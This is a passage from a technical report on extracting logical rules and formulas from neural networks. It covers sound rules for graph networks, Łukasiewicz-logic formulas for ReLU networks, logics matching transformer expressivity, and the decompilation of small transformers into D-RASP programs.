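In 2025, two papers extended rule extraction to other common designs. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) covers networks that compute a vector for each entity and then use a scoring function to decide whether a relation holds between any two entities. Such a network can predict that Ana lives in Oslo even if no fact links the two.

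It still cannot learn the example rule properly. The vectors for Ana and Oslo may record that Ana has an employer and that some company is based in Oslo, but not whether it is the same company. Morris and colleagues proved that if a chain rule like this is sound for a monotonic network that takes maximums, a looser rule must be sound too. Given one company with staff in Oslo and another with staff in Lima, the network would place every employee in both cities.

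Their experiments also show why the number of sound rules is a poor measure of success. With one scoring function on a NELL benchmark, an average of 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules were sound, which means the network had learned that almost everything implies almost everything else. It found every true fact, but its accuracy was only 53%.

Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that average over neighbours. Even with non-negative weights, these have very few sound Datalog-style rules. Suppose the rule "if x has a neighbour with label p, then q(x)" is sound. It must still hold when x has one neighbour with label p and a million without it. The average is then almost zero, as it would be if no neighbour had the label. They proved that "if x has any neighbour, then q(x)" must therefore also be sound,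 which makes the label irrelevant. On a dataset built from symmetry rules, such a network was 100% accurate but had on average fewer than one sound rule of the kind they searched for.

Some of the rules they did find were absurd. On a dataset about a university, where the networks were about 91.5% accurate, one sound rule was that everything is a publication. Morris and Horrocks attribute this to publications having no incoming links in the dataset. Extraction was useful here because it exposed a serious mistake that was not apparent from the accuracy figure.

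They also give a way to explain any single prediction with a sound rule. The rule describes the node's surroundings and adds upper limits, such as "and x has no more than two neighbours of this kind", to stop new neighbours from diluting the average. On the university data, these rules had 25 conditions on average, so a rule may be sound but apply to hardly any other node.

### Decision trees that imitate the network

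Another option is to leave the network unrestricted and accept an approximation. In *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024) distil trained graph networks into decision trees whose tests come from an extension of C². A test might check, for example, whether a node has at least two neighbours with label p. The method works with several network designs, and the trees are compact and about as accurate as the networks.

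When C² can express the correct answer, the trees can be more accurate than the networks they came from. Like TREPAN's tree for promoters, such a tree doesn't reproduce some of the network's mistakes. Morris and Horrocks point out that rules read from such trees are not provably sound for the network. Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf (2024) found in *EDGE* that logical explanations had lower fidelity than explanations that pick out an influential part of the input graph.

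The size of a decision tree extracted from a graph network can depend heavily on which tests the tree can use. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) considers whether two given nodes are at most two steps apart, which a graph network can determine by passing messages twice. A decision tree that tests one edge at a time has to rule out every possible midpoint separately, so in a graph of 22 nodes it needs more than a million leaves. A tree that can test whether any neighbour of one node is linked to the other needs only a couple of tests. The paper proves that efficient distillation is possible under certain assumptions about the network's structure, but does not claim that its method scales to large graphs in practice.

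### The price of exact rules

The networks with exact rules had to satisfy restrictions from the start of training. Deleting the negative weights from an arbitrary trained network would not make the method work for that network, because the rules would describe the altered version instead.

How much the restrictions matter depends on the task. Tena Cucala and colleagues suggest credit decisions as a possible use for their 2022 design. If a monotonic network predicts "approve" for an applicant, adding more facts cannot change that prediction, even if they show missed payments. Engineers could train it to predict "refuse" instead, but then no evidence of repayment could reverse a refusal. They could also supply "has no missed payments" as an input fact, but then they would have to decide which absences matter instead of having the network learn this.

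## ReLU networks as formulas with degrees of truth

A ReLU neuron can output 0.6, but a proposition in two-valued logic is either true or false. This mismatch caused one of the gaps in the fibring theorem, where no proposition could describe the vector (0.6, 0.6). The counting logics for graph networks avoid the mismatch by having a separate formula for each value a neuron can take, which works only if there are finitely many values. Another option is to let propositions be true to a degree, so that an activation of 0.6 is a truth value.

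### Łukasiewicz logic

Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski published a logic of this kind in 1930. Truth values in Łukasiewicz logic are numbers from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the connectives are simple arithmetic:

| Formula | Truth value | If x = 0.6 and y = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| ¬x ("not") | 1 − x | 0.4 |
| x ⊕ y ("or") | min(1, x + y) | 1 |
| x ⊙ y ("and") | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.3 |

If x and y are 0 or 1, these operations are the ordinary "not", "or" and "and". For values between 0 and 1, unlike in ordinary logic, combining a proposition with itself changes its degree of truth. If x is 0.6, then x ⊕ x is 1 and x ⊙ x is 0.2.

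In 1951, Robert McNaughton proved that a function whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1 is the truth value of some formula of Łukasiewicz logic exactly when it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. A piece can be 2x − y, for example, but not x/2 or x². Logicians call these functions McNaughton functions.

ReLU networks also compute continuous functions made of linear pieces. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, showed that every ReLU network with integer weights and biases, and with inputs and output between 0 and 1, has an equivalent formula, and that the converse also holds. They also gave an algorithm for finding the formula. The two earlier methods they compare it with work only for functions of a single input.

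### Extracting a formula from one neuron

Consider a neuron that computes 2x − y and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. As in the graph networks, σ stands for the clipping. The algorithm relies on a rule that lowers the coefficient of x by one:

σ(f) = (σ(f − x) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(f − x + 1)

Here f is 2x − y, so f − x is x − y. This leaves two simpler neurons to translate:

1. σ(x − y) is max(0, x − y), which is the truth value of x ⊙ ¬y.
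2. σ(x − y + 1) is min(1, x + 1 − y), which is the truth value of x ⊕ ¬y.

Putting these into the rule gives the neuron's formula:

σ(2x − y) = ((x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ x) ⊙ (x ⊕ ¬y)

We can check it on two inputs:

| x | y | x ⊙ ¬y | (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ x | x ⊕ ¬y | Whole formula | 2x − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When both inputs are 0 or 1, the neuron's output depends only on x, but for values in between it also depends on y. The formula is easy to misread on this point because with ordinary "and" and "or" it would simplify to x.

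### Extracting a formula from a whole network

For a whole network with integer weights, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Replace each ReLU neuron with clipped neurons. Since the inputs are bounded, so is each neuron's total t. If t never exceeds 3, for example, then ReLU(t) equals σ(t) + σ(t − 1) + σ(t − 2).
2. Translate each clipped neuron by applying the rule until only simple cases remain. If a coefficient is negative, first use the fact that σ(f) equals ¬σ(1 − f).
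3. Substitute the formulas into one another, layer by layer, until the output's formula contains only the network's inputs.

Zhang and Bölcskei illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0. The first step turns it into σ(2x) − σ(2x − 1). The two clipped neurons have the formulas x ⊕ x and x ⊙ x, and the output neuron subtracts the second from the first, which gives:

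(x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x)

The formula "x or x, but not both x and x" is a contradiction in two-valued logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, it is completely true when x is ½ and less true the further x is from ½, so we can read it as "x is about half true".

### How long the formulas get

The last formula contains x four times. If we feed the network's output into a second copy, we substitute the whole formula for each x, which gives 16 occurrences. With s copies, there are 4ˢ. Five copies have only 15 neurons in total, but their formula contains x 1,024 times.

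The formula would be much longer if the network were shallow. A network with one hidden layer can compute the same function, which has 2ˢ linear pieces, but it needs 2ˢ hidden neurons with weights of 2ˢ. Zhang and Bölcskei calculate that the algorithm's formula then grows like 2 to the power 2ˢ⁺¹, an exponent that doubles with each added copy. The algorithm can therefore return formulas of very different lengths for the same function, depending on how the network computes it.

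Much of the length in the deep case comes from repetition. If we skip the third step and keep a separate formula for each neuron, the five copies need only 30 occurrences of propositions in total.

Large weights and many inputs are harder to handle because they make the formula for a single neuron long. Each use of the rule replaces one neuron with two simpler ones, so the formula can have up to 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences, where m is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The "at least 6 of 11" neuron from the beginning of the report becomes σ(x₁ + … + x₁₁ − 5). Its bound is 2,047 occurrences, and the rule produces 923. Shorter formulas sometimes exist. For neurons with one input, Zhang and Bölcskei cite a procedure whose formulas grow with the square of the weight instead of exponentially.

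Trained weights are rarely integers, so Zhang and Bölcskei extend the method in two ways, one of which handles rational weights by adding operators that divide a truth value by a whole number. If s is the lowest common denominator of a neuron's weights and bias, the method replaces the neuron with s neurons that have integer weights. The formula then divides each of their truth values by s and adds the results. For σ(0.1x) with the weight stored in 32 bits, the denominator is as large as in the graph-network example, and more than 13 million of the resulting neurons can have nonzero outputs.

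For real weights, they add an operator Δᵣ that multiplies a truth value by any number r from 0 to 1. The neuron σ(0.1x) then has the short formula Δ₀.₁x, and σ(x/√2 − 2y) becomes Δᵣx ⊙ ¬(y ⊕ y) with r = 1/√2. One use of the modified rule removes a whole weight of up to 1, so the formula's length depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of decimal places in the weights. But the doubling remains, and a neuron with 100 inputs and weights between −1 and 1 could need a formula with around 10³⁰ occurrences.

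### Formulas from trained networks

Zhang and Bölcskei tested the algorithm on networks built from randomly generated formulas, not on trained networks. When they built deep networks that followed the structure of the formulas, the extracted formulas were almost exactly as long as the originals. This shows that the algorithm can recover a short formula from a network whose structure follows that formula, but nothing in ordinary training favors such a structure.

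Leandro (2018), in *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics*, changed the training instead. After each training step, the program pushes the weights towards −1, 0 or 1. When training ends, it rounds the weights, discards the network if rounding has made it less accurate, and removes unnecessary connections. A neuron with such weights and a suitable bias is an "and" or an "or" of its inputs, some of them negated.

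In one test, Leandro computed the truth value of a formula made of four if-then statements about six propositions. Each proposition could have one of four degrees of truth, which gave 4,096 cases. A network trained on these cases had 100% accuracy, and its neurons translated back into the same four statements.

The other main test used descriptions of 8,124 mushrooms, labelled edible or poisonous. The field guide behind the data warns that no simple rule separates the two. Leandro first used the method to select a few relevant properties, each a particular value of a feature such as odour or gill size. One network trained on these had the following formula:

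(A₂ ⊙ ¬A₅ ⊙ A₇) ⊕ (A₂ ⊙ A₄ ⊙ ¬A₈)

It misclassified 48 cases. A stricter stopping criterion produced a network with 32 errors, but its formula had twelve occurrences of propositions instead of six. Networks could reach perfect accuracy once Leandro accepted neurons that were neither a plain "and" nor a plain "or". Leandro replaced these neurons in one such network with the closest simple formulas, and the resulting formula misclassified 40 cases, all of which the network had classified correctly.

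By McNaughton's theorem, the networks cannot express more than the logic. Leandro concludes that they can, and calls such neurons "unrepresentable". One of Leandro's examples is σ(y + z − x), for which the paper offers three approximations, each wrong on one of the eight true-or-false inputs. The rule from the previous sections gives an exact formula, ((z ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ y) ⊙ (z ⊕ ¬x). It is longer, with five occurrences of propositions compared with three in each approximation.

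The mushroom formulas are readable, but their degrees of truth have little to do with real mushrooms. The original data recorded each property only as present or absent. Leandro added an artificial copy of each case with all its truth values halved, and labelled the copies of edible mushrooms as poisonous, because this made training faster and produced fewer unrepresentable neurons.

### Rewriting one network into another

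Leandro also trained networks repeatedly on the truth table for min(x, y). Different runs produced different formulas, all equivalent on that table. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, proved that if two networks compute the same function, the axioms of the logic are enough to turn one network's formula into the other's.

One of their examples concerns two networks that compute the larger of x and y. One adds ReLU(x − y) to y, and the other adds ReLU(y − x) to x. The algorithm returns y ⊕ (x ⊙ ¬y) for the first and x ⊕ ¬(¬y ⊕ x) for the second. Five steps connect them:

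1. Swap the two sides of ⊕ to get (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y.
2. Apply the axiom (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x. Both sides equal the larger of x and y.
3. Replace y with ¬¬y inside the brackets.
4. Use one of De Morgan's laws to turn ¬¬y ⊙ ¬x into ¬(¬y ⊕ x).
5. Swap the two sides of ⊕ again.

Chang's completeness theorem, from the late 1950s, guarantees that such a sequence always exists. If two formulas have the same truth value for every assignment of numbers from 0 to 1, a finite number of axiom applications turns one into the other. The extracted formulas have the same values as their networks, so this applies to any two networks that compute the same function, however different their weights and layers are. Conversely, if the axioms turn one network's formula into another's, the two networks compute the same function, because applying an axiom never changes a formula's truth value.

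The theorem excludes networks with obvious redundancies, such as duplicate neurons or neurons that always output 0. Zhang and Bölcskei first prove it for integer weights, then use the corresponding completeness theorems to extend it to rational and real weights. Rescaling the inputs and outputs also extends the theorem to networks whose values lie outside the range from 0 to 1.

Researchers already knew some ways to change a network without changing its function, such as reordering the neurons in a layer or multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For networks with the tanh activation function, changes within single layers account for all the redundancy. ReLU networks also allow changes that span several layers, and the axioms cover these too. For example, the following two networks have different numbers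 of neurons, but both compute max(0, 6x − 5) for x between 0 and 1:

- ReLU(ReLU(4x − 3) + ReLU(2x − 1) − 1)
- ReLU(3·ReLU(2x − 1) − 2)

Both formulas consist of six copies of x joined by ⊙, and they differ only in where the brackets go. The fully substituted formula therefore keeps almost no information about how each network works, which matters because several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Zhang and Bölcskei instead keep one formula per neuron and a record of the connections, which lets them reconstruct the original network exactly.

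The proof gives no practical way to find the rewriting steps. In two-valued logic, we can reduce both formulas to a standard form by fixed rules and check whether the results match. Zhang and Bölcskei know of no such set of rules for Łukasiewicz logic. A program could try every derivation until it reaches the second formula, but the search would never end if the two networks compute different functions.

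Hardware also stores numbers with limited precision. For networks with integer weights whose inputs all lie on a fixed grid, such as multiples of 1/256, a larger set of axioms is complete. Two networks that agree on the grid then count as equivalent, even if they differ between its points.

### Activations of any size

Truth values in Łukasiewicz logic lie between 0 and 1, but the activations of ordinary ReLU networks can be negative at the input and very large elsewhere. Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026), in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, match networks with rational weights to Rational Pavelka logic, which is Łukasiewicz logic plus a constant for every rational truth value. They choose a number k large enough for the calculation and map the range from −k to k onto 0 to 1, so an activation of 0 becomes the truth value ½.

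Take the neuron ReLU(x + 1) with x between −1 and 1. Its output can reach 2, so we can choose k = 2. If p is the rescaled input, the neuron's formula is:

(p ⊕ ¼) ∨ ½

Here ∨ picks the larger of two truth values. When x is 0.6, p is 0.65 and the formula's value is 0.9, which corresponds to an activation of 1.6. Taking the maximum with ½ implements the ReLU, and ¼ is the rescaled bias. Plain Łukasiewicz logic cannot express this formula, because at p = 0 all its formulas have the value 0 or 1, never ½.

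If x could be anywhere between −9 and 9, we would need k = 10, and the constant ¼ would become 1/20. Each formula covers infinitely many inputs, but a wider input range can require a new formula. In the other direction, Heiman and colleagues translate every formula into a network without rescaling.

The constants also make it possible to state guarantees. In this logic, "if ¾ then A" is completely true exactly when A is at least ¾ true. If A is the formula of a network with k = 2, then "if ¾ then A" is completely true for every input in the range exactly when the network's output never falls below 1. Rational Pavelka logic also has a completeness theorem that connects degrees of truth with degrees of provability, so logical proofs could in principle establish such guarantees.

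### The value of an exact formula

Unlike the fibred formula □(p₁ ∧ p₂), these formulas describe the network's function completely, and the logic's axioms let a program reason with them.

But for ordinary trained networks, an exact formula is unlikely to help a person understand what the network has learned. The weights reappear in it as multipliers, or as constants and repeated terms. A single formula for the whole network can be far longer than the network itself, while keeping one formula per neuron gives roughly the same diagram with different labels. Even for a single neuron, "2x − y, clipped to the range from 0 to 1" is easier to understand than ((x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ x) ⊙ (x ⊕ ¬y). Heiman and colleagues themselves call it debatable whether fuzzy logic, the family of logics with degrees of truth, is easy for people to process.

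The formulas may be more useful to programs. In Zhang and Bölcskei's 2026 paper, one network has the formula (x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y)). The axioms reduce the second part to 0, so an engineer can delete the corresponding neurons without testing any inputs. However, the paper does not show that this is faster than analysing the network directly. To check whether an output stays between 0 and 1, the paper's own procedure for building networks uses an existing network verifier, which splits the problem into cases and bounds the output in each.

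The most readable example is Leandro's mushroom formula, which describes everything the network does using six occurrences of propositions. A mushroom expert could read it and object to particular conditions. To get a formula this short, Leandro had to restrict the weights during training, narrow the data to a few properties and accept 48 errors.

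## Small transformers translated into programs

Leandro obtained a readable formula by restricting a network's weights during training. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (ICML 2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained small transformers in the ordinary way and still extracted short programs, some only three lines long. Their method builds on earlier work that matched transformers to logics.

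### Strings as Kripke models

Theoretical work usually treats a transformer as a device that reads a string of symbols and then answers "yes" or "no". We can turn a string into a Kripke model by taking its positions as worlds and letting each position reach the ones before it. The proposition a is true at positions that hold the symbol a, so ◇a is true at a position when an a occurs before it. This suits models like GPT-2, whose masked attention never passes information from later positions to earlier ones.

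Temporal logic has other operators, such as "since". The formula "A since B" is true at a position if B was true at some earlier position and A has been true at every position in between. For example, if # ∧ (b since #) is true at the last position, the string ends with two #s with only b's between them.

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves that every formula of temporal logic with "since" and its mirror image "until" has a masked hard-attention transformer that accepts the same strings, and that every such transformer has an equivalent formula. Hard attention here means that a single position gets all the weight, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The description is uniform, meaning that one formula covers strings of every length. The proof works because each position copies from one other position instead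 of averaging over several, so only finitely many activations can occur.

Actual language models use soft attention, which spreads weight over many positions, and store each number in a fixed number of bits. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, proved that masked transformers with these two properties are exactly as expressive as a weaker temporal logic, whose only temporal operator is ◇ for earlier positions. The logic is weaker because of rounding. When attention spreads evenly over a long enough string, each position's share rounds to zero. The network can still detect whether something occurred earlier, but it cannot count occurrences accurately in strings of every length.

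Other results hold in only one direction. An upper bound means that every transformer of some kind has an equivalent formula, although some formulas may have no equivalent transformer. A lower bound is the reverse. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) gives an upper bound for transformers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the string's length. Its logic is first-order logic with an added quantifier for "at least half of the positions". C-RASP, a small language by Andy Yang and David Chiang, compares counts taken over the positions so far, as in #a ≥ #b + 1. It resembles the counting logic K# for graph networks, with earlier positions in place of neighbours.

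| Masked transformers with | Logic | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention | Temporal logic with "since" and "until" | Exact |
| Soft attention, fixed precision | Temporal logic with only ◇ | Exact |
| Soft attention, fixed precision | C-RASP | Upper bound |
| Soft attention, unlimited precision | C-RASP | Lower bound |
| Soft attention, logarithmic precision | First-order logic with majority | Upper bound |

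The two exact results assume that the network gets information about positions only through the mask, though both papers also consider position vectors. Neither result covers the unmasked encoders for which El Harzli and colleagues gave non-uniform fibred formulas.

### Deciding questions about transformers

As with graph networks, an exact logic can let us answer questions about every input at once. Li and Cotterell show that each formula in their logic has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads the string. To find out whether a transformer accepts any string, a program can build the automaton and check whether the automaton can reach an accepting state. The same approach works for hard attention, since the formulas of temporal logic also have equivalent finite automata. In either case, the automaton may be far too large to build in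 practice.

Majority quantifiers are harder to handle. *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (2020) proves that no program can always determine whether some string satisfies a given formula of first-order logic with majority, even if the formula uses only two variables. This result may not extend to log-precision transformers, because some of those formulas may not correspond to any transformer.

### One formula for each dimension

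At each position, a transformer holds a vector of perhaps 256 numbers. According to Huang and colleagues, the theoretical translations usually create a formula for each dimension of this vector. Such a formula has exact truth conditions, but a single dimension, like a single neuron, seldom has a meaning that people can name. A wider network also needs more formulas, even if it solves the same problem in the same way.

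Suppose the vectors have only two entries, with the symbol a stored as (2, 1) and b as (1, −2). If an attention head uses these vectors as both queries and keys, two positions with the same symbol score 5, and two with different symbols score 0:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 5 |

The table shows that the head favours positions with the same symbol as the current one. This would not be obvious from separate formulas for the first and second entries. Changing a to (1, 2) and b to (2, −1) would also change those formulas but leave every score in the table the same.

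### A programming language for transformers

Huang and colleagues write their programs in terms of such tables, using a dialect of RASP. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP in 2021 to describe transformer computations using a few basic operations. By 2023, researchers could compile RASP programs into transformer weights. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen modified the transformer to make it interpretable by design. Neither technique could recover a program from an ordinary trained transformer.

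The new dialect, D-RASP, starts with two variables, one for the symbol at each position and one for the position's number. It has four main operations:

- **Select** uses a table to score each pair of positions, as in the example with a and b.
- **Aggregate** turns the scores into shares with softmax and averages a variable over all positions so far, weighted by those shares.
- An **elementwise operation** applies some function separately at each position.
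- **Project** uses a table to turn a variable into a score for each possible next symbol.

Huang and colleagues proved that D-RASP and C-RASP compute exactly the same functions if D-RASP programs round their results, do not use position numbers, and have only certain kinds of numbers in their tables. An extracted program that meets these conditions therefore has an equivalent in a counting logic. Much like the method for graph networks with a finite spectrum, the proof introduces a formula for each value that each entry of a variable can take, so the program is usually easier to read than its logical equivalent.

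### From weights to a program

The translation begins with the first layer. A transformer represents position i as yᵢ = E·tokenᵢ + P·posᵢ, where E contains a learned vector for each symbol and P a learned vector for each position. An attention head with matrices Q and K gives positions i and j this score:

yᵢᵀ QᵀK yⱼ

Substituting the two sums and multiplying out gives four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. The first is tokenᵢᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) tokenⱼ. The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for each symbol, so the internal dimensions no longer appear. Each term becomes a select operation with its own table.

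Later layers work in the same way. The vector at each position is a sum of contributions, each of which has followed a particular path through the earlier attention heads. The program has a separate variable for every path. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so four layers take it from 2 to 20,000. In the fourth layer, each head compares 2,000 variables with one another, which requires 4 million lines per head. The full program for one such network had 16,201,616 lines.

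Layer normalisation complicates this translation because it divides a vector by the spread of its entries. The spread depends on all the contributions together, so they no longer add up separately. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the spread with negligible effect on the network's answers. They prove that if this assumption holds strictly, a GPT-2-style transformer and its D-RASP program always give the same output. In practice, they train the constants to keep the outputs as close as possible to the original network's, then test how often the answers still agree.

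### Cutting the program down

Most of the 16 million lines turn out to be unnecessary. To test a connection, the method replaces the information it carries with a learned constant. It tests all connections at once by giving each a trainable gate, and the training penalises both open gates and changes in the network's output. The first round cuts connections between whole components, the second cuts individual paths, and the third cuts terms in the attention scores, so most of the lines never have to be written out.

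The method next replaces the remaining tables and elementwise operations with simple primitives from a library. These include "same symbol" and "the position just before" for tables, and "keep only the largest entry" for elementwise operations. When no primitive fits, the method simplifies the table's numbers, or shows the elementwise operation's outputs for a range of sample inputs so that a person can work out what it does.

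Finally, Huang and colleagues compare the pruned network with the original on random strings. Match accuracy, their version of fidelity, is the share of strings on which the two networks agree at every position that counts in training. They try different penalties and select the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%, or count the decompilation as failed if there is none.

The program for finding the most frequent letter in a string has three lines:

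1. Average the symbols over all positions so far, which gives each symbol's share of the string.
2. Use the letters' shares as their scores, and ignore special markers.
3. Predict the letter with the highest score.

For the string "obro", the letter o has twice the share of b or r, so the program predicts o. The 56-line full translation of a one-layer network and the 16,201,616-line full translation of a four-layer network both yielded this program.

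### A program for nested brackets

A slightly harder task concerns strings of brackets, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. The brackets must match, and no more than four may be open at once. After each symbol, the network has to list everything that could come next, including the end of the string. The extracted program works as follows:

1. Compute the shares of a, of b and of the marker that starts every string.
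2. Apply an elementwise operation that turns the three shares into scores for a, b and the end of the string.
3. List every option with a positive score.

The conditions in the second step compare counts. Another a can follow if #a − #b is less than 4, a b can follow if #a is greater than #b, and the string can end if the two are equal. The program has only the symbols' shares, not their counts, but each string has exactly one start marker, so the marker's share serves as a unit. The first condition is then that the share of a minus the share of b is less than four times the share of the marker.

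| Read so far | Share of a | Share of b | Share of marker | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | a or end |
| a a b | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | a or b |
| a a a a | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | b |
| a a b b | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | a or end |

The start marker is essential here because without it, the share of a in a string of only a's would always be 1, whether the string had two a's or four. Yang, Chiang and Angluin describe earlier experiments in which transformers could learn brackets up to depth two with such a marker but not without one.

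Their own hand-written program for depth two uses a different algorithm. It finds each opening bracket that is immediately followed by a closing bracket, sets these pairs aside, and checks that the remaining brackets match in the same way. A network can therefore handle brackets correctly without counting them.

By Li and Cotterell's theorem, fixed-precision transformers without position vectors cannot recognize bounded brackets. The counting program is consistent with this because the marker's share shrinks as the string grows and eventually rounds to zero. Huang and colleagues tested strings of up to 150 symbols, where the marker's share is still large enough to use.

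### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that did best on the longer strings. They expected this choice to matter because an earlier conjecture held that transformers generalise to longer inputs when the task has a short RASP program. The conjecture is about tasks, and nobody had been able to check whether the trained networks ran such programs.

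| Tasks | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks on which the transformers did not generalise were binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and parity (determining whether the number of 1s is even). Parity illustrates the gap between what a transformer can compute and what it learns in training. According to Yang, Chiang and Angluin, researchers have constructed soft-attention transformers that compute parity, but transformers don't learn it in practice.

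Several of the successful programs match theorists' predictions. To copy a string without repeated symbols, for instance, a network first records the preceding symbol at each position. It then finds the earlier position whose recorded symbol matches the current symbol, and outputs the symbol at that position. If the original string is 7 4 9 and the network has just written 4, it finds the position where the preceding symbol was 4 and writes 9. Interpretability researchers call this mechanism an induction head.

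### What a successful program establishes

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give another example of different mechanisms that produce the same answers. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two use counting. They turned each program into 100 transformers, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

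Huang and colleagues have better evidence than agreement alone, because they derive their programs from the network's weights and intervene on its connections. Their method can also detect changes in mechanism that accuracy does not reveal. They decompiled a network trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, at two stages of training when its accuracy was almost perfect. The earlier program adds two matching scores, while the later one combines three symbols into a single variable and matches on that.

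However, the pruning searches for a small part of the network that can reproduce the whole network's answers. If a network had two mechanisms for the same task, the penalty would favour dropping one, and the program would describe only the other. People also have to do some of the interpreting, because primitives replaced only 19% of the elementwise operations and about a third of the select and project operations. In the bracket program, no primitive fitted the elementwise operation, so Huang and colleagues inferred the three counting conditions from sample inputs and outputs.

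The 90% threshold applies to the pruned network, and the more readable version can fall below it. For a network that had to find the majority in each of three interleaved strings, the match was 92% after pruning but 80% after the replacement with primitives. The replacement made little difference for most of the other programs.

### No short program, or a program the method missed?

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks rather than to their method. They argue that networks which fail on longer strings probably rely on tangled heuristics, so there is no short program to find. Their main comparison on algorithmic tasks, which includes several networks for the same task, supports this. Decompilation succeeded exactly when accuracy on the longest strings was at least 90%.

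The five formal languages whose networks generalised but could not be decompiled are harder to explain in this way. All five networks were 100% accurate on the longest strings, and decompilation failed at the same step for each, when a constant replaced the spread in layer normalisation. One of the languages was brackets up to depth three. Decompilation succeeded for depths two, four and twelve, and changing one number in the depth-four program would make it correct for depth three. The depth-three network may compute its answers differently, or it may run nearly the same program but depend on layer normalisation for part of the calculation, for example to enlarge the small differences between shares in long strings.

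Another of the five languages consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that end with a 0 followed by any number of 2s. Huang and colleagues point to the theoretical result that C-RASP cannot express it. But it is easy to express in temporal logic, as 0 ∨ (2 ∧ (2 since 0)). A few lines of D-RASP are also enough for strings up to a maximum length, because D-RASP programs can use position numbers. Such a program can give later positions higher scores and 2s a very low score, then check whether the symbol with nearly all the weight is a 0. The C-RASP result therefore doesn't explain why the method found no short D-RASP program.

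Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could miss a short program if layer normalisation matters, but they consider this uncommon. When they pruned the failed networks with layer normalisation left intact, most still needed a large share of their connections. This is some evidence for their view, although it does not rule out a short program in any particular network.

The link between generalising and decompiling is also looser than the main comparison suggests. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) writes that "models that do not length-generalize cannot be decompiled". But when the team trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, there were exceptions in both directions:

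| Task | Generalised | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in three interleaved strings | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Copying without repeated pairs | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whether a network can be decompiled sometimes depends on which strings the program has to match. If the network makes mistakes on long strings, a program that matches it there has to reproduce them. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but poor on longer strings, and repeated the process using only the training lengths. Three of them could then be decompiled. So a failure sometimes means only that no short program reproduces the network's mistakes, even though one matches it on the training lengths.

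### The limits of size

The networks in these experiments had at most four layers, four heads per layer and 256 dimensions, and each learned a single artificial task. They also used GPT-2's method of representing positions, which many newer models do not use. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers with twelve heads each, and its full D-RASP translation would have roughly 6 × 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing them all out, but it helps only if a small part of the network can reproduce the whole network's answers.

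Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model is equivalent to a simple RASP program, because its training data covers everything from grammar to facts about the world. They suggest that it might still contain short programs for particular tasks. Researchers have found induction heads in real language models, and these work in essentially the same way as the copying program. Other researchers have converted pretrained language models into circuits of true-or-false predicates rather than RASP programs.

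## Two language models converted into circuits of true-or-false predicates

In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) converted two pretrained language models, DistilGPT2 and BERT-base, into logic circuits that can run in their place. DistilGPT2 is a smaller relative of GPT-2 with six blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and a feedforward layer. BERT-base has twelve blocks, and its attention covers the words after each position as well as those before. The team first trained both models further to label tweets with one of four emotions, so the circuits classify tweets rather than generate text.

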